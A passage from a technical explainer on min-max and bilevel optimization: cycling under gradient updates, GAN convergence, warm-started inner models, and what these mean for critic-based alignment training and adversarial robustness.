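Squaring and adding these gives $x_{\text{new}}^2 + y_{\text{new}}^2 = 1.01\,(x^2+y^2)$, so the players move away from the solution at every step, wherever they start. A smaller learning rate $\eta$ only slows them down, because the factor is $1+\eta^2$.

With alternating updates in which $x$ moves first, the quantity $x^2 + y^2 - 0.1xy$ is the same after every round. (If $y$ moves first, the last term changes sign.) The players therefore move around a nearly circular ellipse, taking about 63 rounds per lap, and never converge to the origin.

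Nested optimization needs a limit on $y$, because otherwise the best response to any non-zero $x$ is infinite. If $y$ must lie in $[-1,1]$, the best response is $1$ for positive $x$ and $-1$ for negative $x$, so $F(x) = |x|$. The outer player moves 0.1 towards zero at each step, so from $x = 0.5$ it reaches zero in five steps and then stays within 0.1 of it. Alternating updates from $x = 0.5$, $y = 0$ circle the origin forever at a distance of about 0.5. They never reach the limits on $y$, and $F(x)$ keeps rising and falling between 0 and about 0.5.

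Timescale separation helps here only because of the limits. Without them, the continuous flow conserves $x^2 + y^2/\tau$ at every ratio $\tau$, so a faster inner player only changes the shape of the orbit. With the limits and a large $\tau$, $y$ stays at one limit while $x$ moves directly toward zero. Then $x$ overshoots while $y$ swings to the other limit, and the players settle into a cycle in which $|x|$ reaches $1/\sqrt{\tau}$. At a ratio of 100, $F(x)$ still reaches 0.1, and lowering that peak to 0.01 takes a ratio of 10,000.

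### Why the average can converge when the last iterate does not

Each update of $x$ subtracts 0.1 times the current $y$. Adding up $T$ updates therefore gives the average of $y$ from the first and last values of $x$ alone:

$$\bar y = \frac{x_0 - x_T}{0.1\,T}.$$

On a cycle of radius 1, the numerator never gets much above 2, so after 1,000 rounds the average is within about 0.02 of the solution. The same argument applies to the average of $x$. The identity also holds for simultaneous updates, but under those updates the players' distance from the origin grows exponentially, so the averages diverge too.

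*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) extends this analysis to games $f = x^\top A y$ with any number of parameters. If the geometric mean of the two learning rates is below $2/\|A\|$, where $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector, alternating players stay within a bounded region and at least some fixed distance from the equilibrium. From almost every starting point, they return arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often.

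Bailey and colleagues also bound the regret, which is how much better a player would have done by using one fixed strategy $u$ throughout. For a player that starts at $x_0$ and takes gradient steps of size $\eta$ in turn with its opponent, the total regret is at most $\|u - x_0\|^2/\eta$, regardless of the game's length or the opponent's behavior. If $u$ is at distance 1 from $x_0$ and the step size is 0.1, the total regret is at most 10, which averages to at most 0.01 per round over 1,000 rounds. But a player with low average regret can still be highly exploitable at any given moment. In the cycle, both players' average regret tends to zero while $|x|$ keeps returning to its maximum.

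Until recently the theory of alternating gradient steps covered mainly unconstrained games like this one, though poker programs had relied on alternation for years without a proof that it helped. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, each player's parameters are probabilities that must add up to one. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, prove that the averages converge at a rate of $1/T$ in such games if some equilibrium gives every option a positive probability. They measure error as the sum of both players' exploitabilities. The known rate for simultaneous updates is $1/\sqrt{T}$, so ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes about 100 rounds with alternating updates and 10,000 with simultaneous ones. For games without such an equilibrium they prove the faster rate only locally, but computer-calculated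 worst cases for runs of 5 to 50 rounds suggest that it holds more generally.

Averages are useful in these games because the average of two mixed strategies is a mixed strategy with the average payoff. This does not hold for neural network weights, and a network with averaged weights may behave unlike any of the originals. A developer could instead save many checkpoints and choose one at random for each use, much as an opponent pool does. Even for $f = xy$, this protects only against attackers who choose their attack before the developer draws a checkpoint. On a cycle of radius 1, an attacker who fixes $y$ in advance gains almost nothing on average, but one who sees the chosen $x$ gains $|x|$, which averages 0.64. Most developers release a single late checkpoint, for which these theorems give no guarantee.

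### Extragradient and optimistic steps

The cycle in $f = xy$ arises because each player responds to where the other player is now, which is no longer where it will be after the step. The extragradient method corrects for this with a trial step. Both players take a tentative step, compute their gradients at the resulting point, and then apply those gradients from the original point. The tentative value of $y$ is $y + 0.1x$, so the real update of $x$ is

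$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 0.1(y + 0.1x) = x - 0.1y - 0.01x.$$

The extra term $-0.01x$ pulls $x$ towards zero, and a matching term does the same for $y$. Together they turn the outward spiral into an inward one.

An optimistic step has nearly the same effect but requires only one gradient per player instead of two. It estimates the next gradient by adding the most recent change to the current gradient, so each player moves along twice its current gradient minus its previous one.

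| Update, learning rate 0.1 | Squared distance multiplied by, per step | Distance after 1,000 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.01 | 145 |
| Alternating | 1 on average | between 0.97 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | 0.9901 | 0.007 |
| Optimistic | about 0.990 | 0.006 |

The proof by Lee and colleagues that alternating updates are faster than simultaneous ones requires curvature in both players' variables. The game $f = xy$ has no such curvature, and neither method converges on it. They propose a modification that does converge on bilinear games and needs no additional gradients. The players still alternate, but each computes its gradient at a point beyond the other's latest position. They compared the methods on quadratic games with 100 parameters per player, averaging over 30 runs. With all three condition numbers at 100, simultaneous updates needed about 104,000 gradient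 computations, alternating updates 568, extragradient 309, and the modified method 139. The gap between simultaneous and alternating updates was far larger than the theorem guarantees. In a milder setting with condition numbers of 10, alternating updates needed 106 gradient computations, fewer than the 134 for extragradient.

### Attractors that solve nothing

The extragradient correction has size $\eta^2$, while the step has size $\eta$, so the correction becomes negligible as the learning rate shrinks. Vyas and Azizzadenesheli (2022), in *Competitive Gradient Optimization*, show that an optimistic method with a trial step reduces to the corresponding method without one in the continuous-time limit. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, show that if the learning rates shrink suitably, simultaneous, extragradient and optimistic updates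 all eventually follow the same continuous-time flow, as do their alternating versions, including those with a fixed number of steps per player. An attracting cycle of this flow can therefore trap all of them.

Their first example adds a small term to the bilinear game:

$$f(x,y) = xy + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac12 y^2 - \tfrac14 y^4\right), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01.$$

Under the flow, the squared distance from the origin changes at a rate of $2\varepsilon(y^2 - y^4)$. Averaged over a circle of radius $r$, this rate is $\varepsilon(r^2 - \tfrac34 r^4)$, which is positive when $r^2$ is below $4/3$ and negative when it is above. The players therefore approach a cycle with a radius of about 1.15 from both inside and outside, and their gradients are never both zero on that cycle.

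The outer player's optimum is $x = 0$, where the worst-case loss is $\varepsilon/4 = 0.0025$. On the cycle, $|x|$ reaches 1.15, where a best-responding opponent could raise the loss to about 4.3. The recorded loss never exceeds about 0.7. Extragradient with a fixed learning rate escapes the cycle only if its correction outweighs the added term, which requires $\eta$ to be larger than about $\varepsilon$. Lowering the learning rate, a common response to unstable training, would therefore make escape harder.

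Averaging doesn't reliably help either, because $f$ is no longer convex in $x$ and concave in $y$. Hsieh and colleagues show trajectories whose averages converge to points where the gradients are not zero. In another example, a stable solution lies inside an unstable cycle that repels approaching trajectories, so training is unlikely to find it. Adam, the most common optimizer for GANs, failed on both examples. Both are two-parameter polynomials, though, and Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such cycles occur in large networks.

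### A GAN with one parameter per player

GANs are a good place to look for an answer. The discriminator's output $D(u)$ is its estimated probability that an image $u$ is real. In the original version, the generator minimizes and the discriminator maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real } u}\left[\log D(u)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated } u}\left[\log(1 - D(u))\right].$$

The outer player is again the generator, the network people keep after training. If $p$ and $q$ are the probability densities of real and generated images, the best discriminator is $D^*(u) = p(u)/(p(u)+q(u))$. Against this discriminator, the generator's loss measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero only when they match. The nested problem is therefore well motivated, and researchers can check its solution by comparing generated images with real ones.

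Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) reduce GAN training to one parameter per player in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*. In their Dirac-GAN, every real example is the number 0, the generator always outputs the number $x$, and the discriminator gives an input $u$ the score $yu$. The loss is $h(xy)$ plus a constant, with $h(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$. Since $h$ has slope ½ at zero, the loss near the game's solution is approximately $\tfrac12 xy$ plus a constant.

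As in the bilinear game, the continuous flow conserves $x^2+y^2$, simultaneous updates move outwards at every learning rate, and alternating updates cycle. Mescheder and colleagues also give a condition for when the cycle becomes unstable, given any fixed number of steps per player. At a learning rate of 0.1 with one generator step per round, their formula implies that the cycle stays undamped with up to 1,600 discriminator steps and becomes unstable with more.

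They trace the cycling to the discriminator's slope at the solution. While $x$ is positive, the discriminator learns a slope that pushes the generator towards 0. This slope is steepest when the generator reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. Once real and generated examples coincide, the discriminator's loss no longer depends on its slope, so no gradient flattens it.

The same thing can happen in larger networks when the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, as photographs probably do. The data then do not determine the discriminator's slope at right angles to the surface. Earlier proofs of local convergence assumed distributions spread smoothly through the whole space, and the Dirac-GAN shows that this assumption was necessary.

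Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed separate learning rates for the two networks and proved convergence to a local Nash equilibrium. Their proof assumes that the discriminator converges to a minimum of its loss for a fixed generator, and that the generator converges to a minimum of its own loss with that discriminator fixed. The endpoint is a Nash equilibrium because of the second assumption. The earlier quadratic example, $f = -1.5x^2 + 2xy - 0.5y^2$, violates that assumption, although a fast enough inner player still stabilizes training in that example.

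The first assumption fails in the Dirac-GAN, because no finite $y$ is optimal when $x \neq 0$. Mescheder and colleagues tried separate learning rates on it, and training got no closer to converging. This result is evidence against separate learning rates as a general fix, but it doesn't rule out using them where the discriminator has a well-defined best response.

A penalty on the discriminator's slope does work. Mescheder and colleagues add $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}$ times the squared gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to its input, averaged over real or generated examples. In the Dirac-GAN this is just $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}y^2$, and the eigenvalues of the flow at the solution become

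$$-\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac14}.$$

The eigenvalues have negative real parts for every $\gamma > 0$, so training converges locally if the learning rate is small enough. At $\gamma = 0.2$ the players spiral towards the equilibrium, and their distance from it decays at a rate of 0.1. Convergence is fastest at $\gamma = 1$, where the rate is 0.5. At $\gamma = 10$ the slower part of the motion decays at a rate of only 0.025, because the penalty keeps the discriminator's slope so close to zero that the generator hardly moves.

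In the quadratic example, adding inner curvature eventually ruined the outer player's objective. Here the penalty does not move the solution, because the best discriminator against a perfect generator already has no slope. Mescheder and colleagues also prove local convergence for more general GANs, assuming that the generator can reproduce the data exactly.

### Looking several discriminator steps ahead

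While the discriminator is frozen, a generator does best by producing only the image that the discriminator scores as most real. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, and the generator switches to another. This is one way mode collapse can happen, where a generator produces only a few of the kinds of examples (modes) in the data.

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by including the discriminator's response in the generator's gradient. Before each generator update, the method simulates $K$ discriminator steps from the current parameters. The generator then minimizes the loss at the simulated endpoint, differentiating back through the steps so that the gradient includes the generator's effect on them. Finally, the method discards the simulated steps, and the real discriminator takes an ordinary step.

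In the bilinear game, $K$ simulated steps take $y$ to $y + K\eta x$, so the outer player minimizes

$$x\,(y + K\eta x) = xy + K\eta x^2.$$

Looking ahead thus adds curvature to the outer player's objective, which had none. With $K = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the additional term is $x^2$, and the game converges rather than cycling endlessly. Taking ten real discriminator steps instead would not stop the cycling.

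The benefit comes from the derivative through the simulated steps. By Danskin's theorem, that derivative vanishes if the simulation reaches the discriminator's optimum, so it matters only while the simulated discriminator is still improving.

Metz and colleagues first tested the method on points drawn from eight small clusters arranged in a ring. A standard GAN put nearly all its output on one cluster at a time and moved around the ring without settling. With 10 unrolled steps, the generator spread over all eight clusters and converged. In a harder test, they combined three handwritten digits in each image, which gives 1,000 possible modes. They used two discriminators, both smaller than the generator, and counted the modes that appeared in the output.

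| Modes covered, out of 1,000 | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| Discriminator half the generator's size | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Unrolling 10 steps helped in both cases. The drop from 628 to 524 is small compared with the standard errors of 141 and 56. Doubling the discriminator's relative size helped more than unrolling, since the larger discriminator covered 628 modes with no unrolling and the smaller one reached only 327 with 10 steps. Unrolling lets the generator account for the discriminator's next updates, but it doesn't make a weak discriminator stronger. Metz and colleagues consider none of their measures conclusive alone but find the combined evidence compelling.

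### When the discriminator is too good

In the original GAN, a discriminator that responds perfectly can be just as damaging as one that responds too little or too late. Suppose the discriminator can be any function, every real example is 0, and the generator outputs $x$. For any $x \neq 0$, the best discriminator separates real from generated examples perfectly, and the original loss is 0. At $x = 0$, the loss drops to $-2\log 2 \approx -1.39$. The value function is flat everywhere except at the solution, so nested optimization gives the generator no direction in which to improve.

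*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves a general version of this. If the real and generated distributions do not overlap, or lie on thin surfaces, the optimal discriminator separates them perfectly and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. As a discriminator approaches this optimum, the gradient it passes to the generator shrinks towards zero. A common alternative loss for the generator avoids the vanishing gradient but makes the updates very unstable.

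In their experiment, which *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) also describes, they trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data and froze the generator. They then trained a new discriminator from scratch and measured the gradient the generator would have received. The gradient fell quickly in all three cases, by up to five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator steps.

The original GAN depends to some extent on its discriminator lagging behind, and the right amount of lag is difficult to set. Reducing the tracking error always makes the estimate of $F$ more accurate, but it does not always improve training. Debate could have the same problem, because a debater that loses every time to a best-responding opponent gets no signal about which of its arguments came closest to winning.

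The Wasserstein GAN changes the loss so that a well-trained discriminator still gives the generator useful gradients. Its discriminator, called a critic, can give an image any score, but the score can't change faster than a fixed rate as the image changes. If the maximum rate is 1, the largest possible gap between the average scores of real and generated images equals the Wasserstein distance. This distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, measured as probability mass times distance. It shrinks steadily as the distributions approach each other, even when they don't overlap.

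In the one-parameter example, the Wasserstein loss gives $f = xy$ with $y$ limited to $[-1,1]$, and the value function is $|x|$. Its slope is 1 at any positive $x$, so a fully trained critic always gives the generator a gradient in the right direction. But $f$ is bilinear, so alternating updates cycle again. Mescheder and colleagues show that Wasserstein GANs with a fixed number of critic steps per generator step do not always converge, but do converge if the critic is fully trained before each generator step.

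Failing to converge exactly does not necessarily ruin a GAN's images. Lee and colleagues compared update orders by using Adam to train WGAN-GP, a Wasserstein GAN that limits the critic's rate of change with a gradient penalty. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of a pretrained classifier's representations of real and generated images; lower values are better.

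| FID | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 3.97 | 45.0 | 131.2 |
| Alternating | 1.85 | 24.2 | 9.0 |
| Alternating with extrapolation | 1.53 | 23.8 | 6.3 |

On the bedrooms dataset, the order of updates determined whether training failed or produced reasonable images. The WGAN-GP penalty pulls the critic's slope towards 1 instead of 0, so it does not stop the cycle in the Dirac-GAN. Alternating updates still gave usable results on all three datasets.

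### Networks with no Nash equilibrium

Some GANs cannot converge to a Nash equilibrium because they don't have one. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, show that an equilibrium exists when the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly. They prove that when it cannot, some Wasserstein GANs have no equilibrium, though others still have one.

For example, suppose the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, but the generator can produce only normal distributions with a standard deviation of at most 1. The closest of these to the data has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, at a Wasserstein distance of 0.80. Since the data extend further in both directions than this output, the best critic scores each number $u$ by its absolute value $|u|$. With this critic frozen, the generator can lower its loss by shifting its output in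 either direction. A shift of 3 lowers the recorded loss from 0.80 to $-1.40$ but raises the true distance to 3.00.

The best generator is the Stackelberg solution, but it isn't a Nash equilibrium, because it is best only when the critic can respond. This may be common, since real image generators rarely match their data exactly. *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (2022) cites earlier observations that GAN training may settle at points that are not Nash equilibria and still give good results. This would be less surprising if the best generators in those cases weren't Nash equilibria either.

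### A stable GAN without the usual tricks

GANs long had a reputation for needing poorly understood tricks to train at all. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, January 2025) challenged this with a simplified model called R3GAN. Its loss combines a relativistic term with two penalties that flatten the discriminator, one on real images and one on generated images. The relativistic term scores each generated image relative to a real one, so the generator can't succeed by moving all its images just past a single decision boundary.

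The relativistic term alone does not stop cycling, because in the one-parameter example it gives the same gradients as the ordinary loss. Huang and colleagues proved that adding either penalty makes training converge locally. They then tested four combinations on the 1,000-mode digit dataset with a small network.

| Loss | Penalty on real images only | Penalties on real and generated images |
|---|---|---|
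| Ordinary GAN | Diverged | 693 modes |
| Relativistic GAN | Diverged | 1,000 modes |

Both runs in the middle column diverged early, although a local convergence proof covers each. For the relativistic loss, changing the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 made no difference. The proofs apply only near the solution, and training starts far from it. Early in training, a penalty on real images does little to constrain the discriminator on generated images, and in the failed runs the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded. A local convergence proof is therefore weak evidence that a full training run will succeed.

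Once they had a stable loss, Huang and colleagues rebuilt the network from StyleGAN2, a widely used image generator. In short runs on photographs of faces, with about 25 million parameters per network, StyleGAN2 had an FID of 7.52 (lower is better). Removing its special features raised the FID to 12.46, switching to the new loss lowered it to 11.65, and adding modern network components lowered it to 7.05. After full training, the new model had an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

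Most of the improvement in the short runs came from the architecture, and the stripped-down model had already trained stably with an older penalized loss. The digit experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the new loss. The final design uses a low learning rate, no momentum and no normalization layers, and changing these choices often made StyleGAN training fail. Huang and colleagues have not tested this design on large text-to-image tasks.

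R3GAN is still strong evidence against the claim that adversarial training is inherently unstable. Two networks with opposed objectives can train reliably if the loss restrains the inner player in the right places. It is less clear whether a similar penalty would suit alignment training. A GAN's discriminator can safely become flat at the solution because there is nothing left to detect. But a critic that looks for rare flaws in a policy's outputs may need to respond sharply to small differences. GAN researchers can also compare generated images with real ones, so they can detect a poor generator even when the discriminator cannot. A developer who trains a policy to produce answers that humans can't easily check has no such reference set.

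## Inner models that are never retrained from scratch

Most inner players, such as a GAN's discriminator, keep their weights from one round to the next. An inner problem can have many equally good solutions, and a player that continues from its last weights may reach a different one than a player retrained from scratch. The outer player may do well with one solution and badly with the other. This problem is separate from the main concern so far, which has been how far the inner player is from its best response.

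Suppose the real data lie on the line $v = 2u$. The inner player fits a line, $v = au + b$, to a single training point chosen by the outer player. Of the infinitely many lines through that point, gradient descent finds the one whose parameters are closest to their starting values, because every step on a point with input $u$ moves $(a,b)$ parallel to $(u,1)$.

Starting from $a = b = 0$, training on the point $(1,2)$ gives $a = 1$, $b = 1$. If the outer player then switches to $(-1,-2)$ and the inner player continues from its current parameters, it reaches $a = 2$, $b = 0$, which fits all the real data. A model that restarts from zero and trains on $(-1,-2)$ also fits that point perfectly, but it reaches $a = 1$, $b = -1$ and misses $(1,2)$ by 2. Training a restarted model on a single point $(u,v)$ can never produce $v = 2u$, because $(a,b)$ stays proportional to $(u,1)$, so $b$ can be zero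 only if $a$ is zero too.

This makes the value function ambiguous, since $F(x)$ depends on which best response the inner player reaches. Classical theory assumes either the best response most favorable to the outer player or the least favorable one. Arbel and Mairal (2022), in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, argue that many machine learning applications do neither. Their formulation replaces $y^*(x)$ with a selection map $\phi(x,y)$, typically the solution an optimizer reaches from $y$. The outer loss becomes $f(x,\phi(x,y))$, which depends on the inner player's past as well as on $x$.

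In a zero-sum game, the choice among tied global optima can't change the outer loss, because every best response gives the same $f$. Training history can still matter in such a game if the inner player reaches only a local optimum. Training with a learned critic is usually not zero-sum, and two critics that fit the current judgments equally well may score the policy's next outputs very differently.

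*On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) recovers a unique inner solution for squared losses by optimizing over functions instead of weights, so networks with identical outputs count as one solution. Its inner and outer losses draw inputs from the same distribution. This approach would not help in the line example, because the inner player trains at one input and the outer loss tests it at others, where the training point does not determine its output.

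### Cold-start and warm-start equilibria

Vicol and colleagues define equilibria for the methods used in practice. Let $\Xi^{(T)}(x,y)$ be the result of $T$ inner steps from $y$ with $x$ held fixed, and $\Xi^{(\infty)}(x,y)$ the point those steps converge to. Each equilibrium pairs an optimal outer choice $x^*$ with inner parameters $y^*$, and the definitions differ in what they require of $y^*$.

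| Method | Inner update in each round | Requirement at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | $y_{\text{new}} = \Xi^{(\infty)}(x, y_0)$ | $y^* = \Xi^{(\infty)}(x^*, y_0)$ |
| Full warm start | $y_{\text{new}} = \Xi^{(\infty)}(x, y_{\text{old}})$ | $y^* = \Xi^{(\infty)}(x^*, y^*)$ |
| Partial warm start | $y_{\text{new}} = \Xi^{(T)}(x, y_{\text{old}})$ | $y^* = \Xi^{(T)}(x^*, y^*)$ |

Alternating updates are partial warm starts, often with fewer than 10 inner steps ($T < 10$). The cold-start requirement ties $y^*$ to the initial weights $y_0$, whereas the warm-start requirements are only that further training leaves $y^*$ unchanged. Every solution to the inner problem meets them, however training reached it. Vicol and colleagues show that for gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, one-step and full warm starts have the same equilibria. If one step leaves $y^*$ unchanged, the gradient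 is zero, so further steps also leave it unchanged. Taking more inner steps per round therefore does not remove the dependence on history.

If the inner loss is strongly convex, it has a single minimum for each $x$, and gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches that minimum from any starting point. Cold start and full warm start then produce the same $y$ in every round, and with exact hypergradients they also produce the same sequence of $x$. A partial warm start can still lag behind the minimum, and the lag can lead the outer player to a different $x$.

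Ivanova and Ablin (2023), in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, study this lag assuming strong convexity. In their small regression experiment, the outer player weighted training examples from two clusters, only one of which was relevant to the test data. Exact nested optimization gave nearly equal weights to the examples in the relevant cluster. With a warm start and one inner step per round, only a few examples kept any weight, and the model generalized poorly. Raising the outer learning rate made the problem worse. Ivanova and Ablin prove that joint training follows the exact path when the outer player is slow enough, so slowing the outer player fixes this failure, as it does the ones caused by too little timescale separation. A full warm start has no lag, but the solution it reaches still depends on its history when the inner problem has many solutions.

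### Two points that trace a whole boundary

Vicol and colleagues tested this with dataset distillation, which compresses a dataset into a few synthetic examples. The outer player chooses the examples, the inner player is a classifier that trains only on them, and the outer loss is the classifier's loss on the original data. In the first experiment, the original data formed two concentric rings, one per class. The outer player chose two synthetic points, one for each class, and the classifier was a four-layer network with 200 hidden units per layer.

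The classifier and the two points were updated alternately, one step each. The classifier took a gradient step on the points at their current positions, and the points moved in the direction that would lower the classifier's loss on the rings. The rings could therefore influence the classifier only through the points.

The jointly trained classifier had nearly the same loss on the rings as one trained on them directly, even though two points seem too few to describe a circular boundary. Over thousands of rounds, the two points had traced out the boundary between the classes, and the classifier had fitted their whole path.

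Vicol and colleagues then trained a new classifier to convergence on the final two points. It classified both correctly but drew a poor boundary for the rings. In case the final positions were an unlucky choice, they also retrained on the pairs from earlier in the run, but none gave a good boundary either. In a variation with three rings and only two points, the outer player could adjust the points' labels as well as their positions. One point's label changed during training, which let the classifier learn all three classes.

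They found the same pattern with images. The outer player learned one or ten synthetic images with soft labels, which can divide an image among several classes. In a separate data augmentation task, it learned a linear network that transformed the training images before the classifier used them. The classifier trained on 50 images, and the outer loss used a validation set.

| Accuracy (%) | Cold start | Warm start | Warm start, then retraining |
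|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 1 synthetic image | 30.7 | 90.8 | 12.9 |
| MNIST digits, 10 synthetic images | 89.1 | 97.5 | 17.1 |
| FashionMNIST, 1 synthetic image | 33.2 | 88.2 | 7.0 |
| FashionMNIST, 10 synthetic images | 83.0 | 94.2 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 1 synthetic image | 17.6 | 50.3 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 10 synthetic images | 46.9 | 59.8 | 8.9 |
| Data augmentation, MNIST | 84.9 | 92.8 | 9.2 |
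| Data augmentation, FashionMNIST | 84.0 | 89.5 | 25.3 |
| Data augmentation, CIFAR-10 | 45.4 | 59.3 | 11.1 |

Each dataset has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. With one synthetic MNIST image, the warm start scored three times as high as the cold start, but a new classifier learned much less from the warm start's final image than from the cold start's. With ten images, a new classifier trained on the warm start's images scored 17.1%, compared with 89.1% for one trained on the cold start's. In all nine rows, choosing between the two methods by joint score would have led to the worse outer solution.

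The soft label of the single MNIST image may explain how the warm start did so well. The label quickly settled on a mixture of three classes under the cold start, but kept changing under the warm start, so the classifier trained on all ten classes over the run.

These accuracies come from the same data that the outer loss used, so the warm-start scores may overstate how well even the jointly trained classifier would do on new images. Vicol and colleagues warn that tuning a few hyperparameters this way can overfit the validation set.

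### How the weights keep old data

The line example shows how weights can retain earlier training points. The values of $(a,b)$ that fit a given training point form a line. Training to convergence projects $(a,b)$ onto that line, meaning it moves $(a,b)$ straight to the nearest place on it. A cold start projects from the origin every time, while a full warm start projects from the previous solution. A partial warm start moves only part of the way to the line.

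The solution lines for $(1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$ cross at right angles, so fitting the second point did not disturb the fit to the first. Usually, fitting a new point undoes some of the earlier fit. If the second point is $(0,0)$ instead, the projection moves $(a,b)$ from $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$, and the model then misses $(1,2)$ by 1. Training again on $(1,2)$ and then $(0,0)$ reduces the miss to 0.5, and each further cycle halves it.

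Vicol and colleagues point out that this is the Kaczmarz algorithm, a 1937 method that solves a system of linear equations by satisfying one equation at a time. It converges to a point that satisfies all the equations, if one exists. An overparameterized network can often fit all the earlier training points at once. The outer player can then pass on a large dataset a little at a time, without any single $x$ containing much of it.

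### Warm starts in larger models

Vicol and colleagues kept their models small because the cold start needed 1,000 to 10,000 inner steps for each outer step. According to *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026), warm starts are still widely used because cold starts take so much computation. *Sharper Analysis of Single-Loop Methods for Bilevel Optimization* (2026) studies warm starts with a single inner step because this matches practice.

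Some outer solutions from larger warm-started runs still work when models are trained from scratch. In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained a 50-million-parameter network to score training text by how much it would help a language model learn. The inner players were eight 400-million-parameter language models that kept their weights between outer steps but restarted from time to time. The researchers then used the scores to filter data for new models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters, all trained from random weights. In the best case, filtering reduced the computation needed to match a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered data by 46.6%, including the computation for filtering but not for training the scorer. Filtering made little difference on C4, a dataset that was already clean.

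The restarts and the eight models probably helped, since a scorer that works for several models at different stages of training can't depend on the history of just one. The task may also have been easier in this respect, because a scoring rule applies to a huge supply of real text and doesn't have to convey the dataset through a couple of moving points.

A good joint result may also come from extra inner training steps, rather than from the outer solution or the inner model's memory of earlier ones. In *Bilevel Graph Structure Learning, Revisited*, Kim and Jang (2026) studied methods that learn a graph, such as the connections between traffic sensors, together with a network that uses it to make predictions. They froze the graph at its initial value and kept the rest of the training schedule. This retained 78%, 101% and 81% of the improvement that researchers would normally credit to the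 learned graph on three traffic-flow datasets, and 37% and 44% on two node-classification tasks. Because the graph never changed, the network could not have retained anything from earlier graphs. Kim and Jang attribute the improvement to the extra inner steps acting as a mild regularizer.

Vicol and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Luketina and colleagues in which a model retrained from scratch with the final hyperparameters did better than the one trained jointly with them. Those hyperparameters controlled added noise and weight penalties, which Vicol and colleagues suggest may explain the difference.

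### New opponents and old ones

These experiments suggest that a good joint result in alignment training may come from how the two models trained together and not from the outer solution itself. A policy and its critic might work well together because the critic trained on every stage of the policy's development. A new critic trained only on the final policy's outputs might miss flaws that the old one caught. Similarly, a defense might hold against the attacker that trained alongside it but fail against a newly trained one. This is an inference from small classifiers, in a task where the outer player benefited from what the inner player retained. An attacker that retains what it learned earlier could just as well be stronger than a new one.

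How much this matters depends on which models are used after training. If a developer deploys the critic with the policy, what the critic retains from earlier training is part of the system, so the joint result is a relevant measure. If outsiders can train their own attackers, only the outer solution carries over from training.

Go provides a closer test. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) started from KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, with both continuing from their previous weights. The final defender beat all the attackers from the first eight rounds. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker from an early checkpoint, without access to the intermediate defenders. Training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, and it won 81% of games when the defender's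 search was limited to 512 simulations per move.

Beating every past opponent was therefore poor evidence of safety against a new one. But the new attacker was not stronger in every respect. At 4,096 simulations per move, it won only 4% of games, while the last attacker from the nine rounds, which had trained for longer, still won 42% at 65,536. A developer who tested only with a new attacker would have missed the weakness that the older one exploited.

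Memory of past opponents also helped the defenders, which continued to beat earlier attackers. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which still included games from every previous round. Irving and colleagues had hoped for a similar benefit from opponent pools in debate. If a policy has stopped cheating, a critic retrained from scratch on the policy's outputs would have few examples of cheating to learn from.

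A developer can restart the weights and still keep the old data. In the line example, a new model that trains on $(1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$ together reaches $a = 2$, $b = 0$ from any initial weights. The result then depends on a dataset that the developer can inspect and reuse, not on the order in which the model was trained on the two points.

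## Shortened inner training in meta-learning and in safety regularizers

Outside zero-sum games, even an inner player that tracks its best response perfectly can leave the outer player in the wrong place, because plain gradients omit the hypergradient's response term. Let

$$g(x,y) = \tfrac12 (y-x)^2, \qquad f(x,y) = \tfrac12 (y-1)^2 + \tfrac14 x^2.$$

The best response is $y^*(x) = x$, so $F(x) = \tfrac12 (x-1)^2 + \tfrac14 x^2$, which has its minimum at $x = 2/3$.

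Under alternating updates with plain gradients, the outer player follows $\nabla_x f = x/2$ to 0, and the inner player follows it. The value function at 0 is 0.5, three times its minimum of 0.167. The plain gradient includes only the direct effect of $x$ on the outer loss. Raising $x$ also raises the best response by the same amount, which changes the outer loss at a rate of $y-1$. The hypergradient adds this term, giving $x/2 + (y-1)$, which is zero at $x = y = 2/3$.

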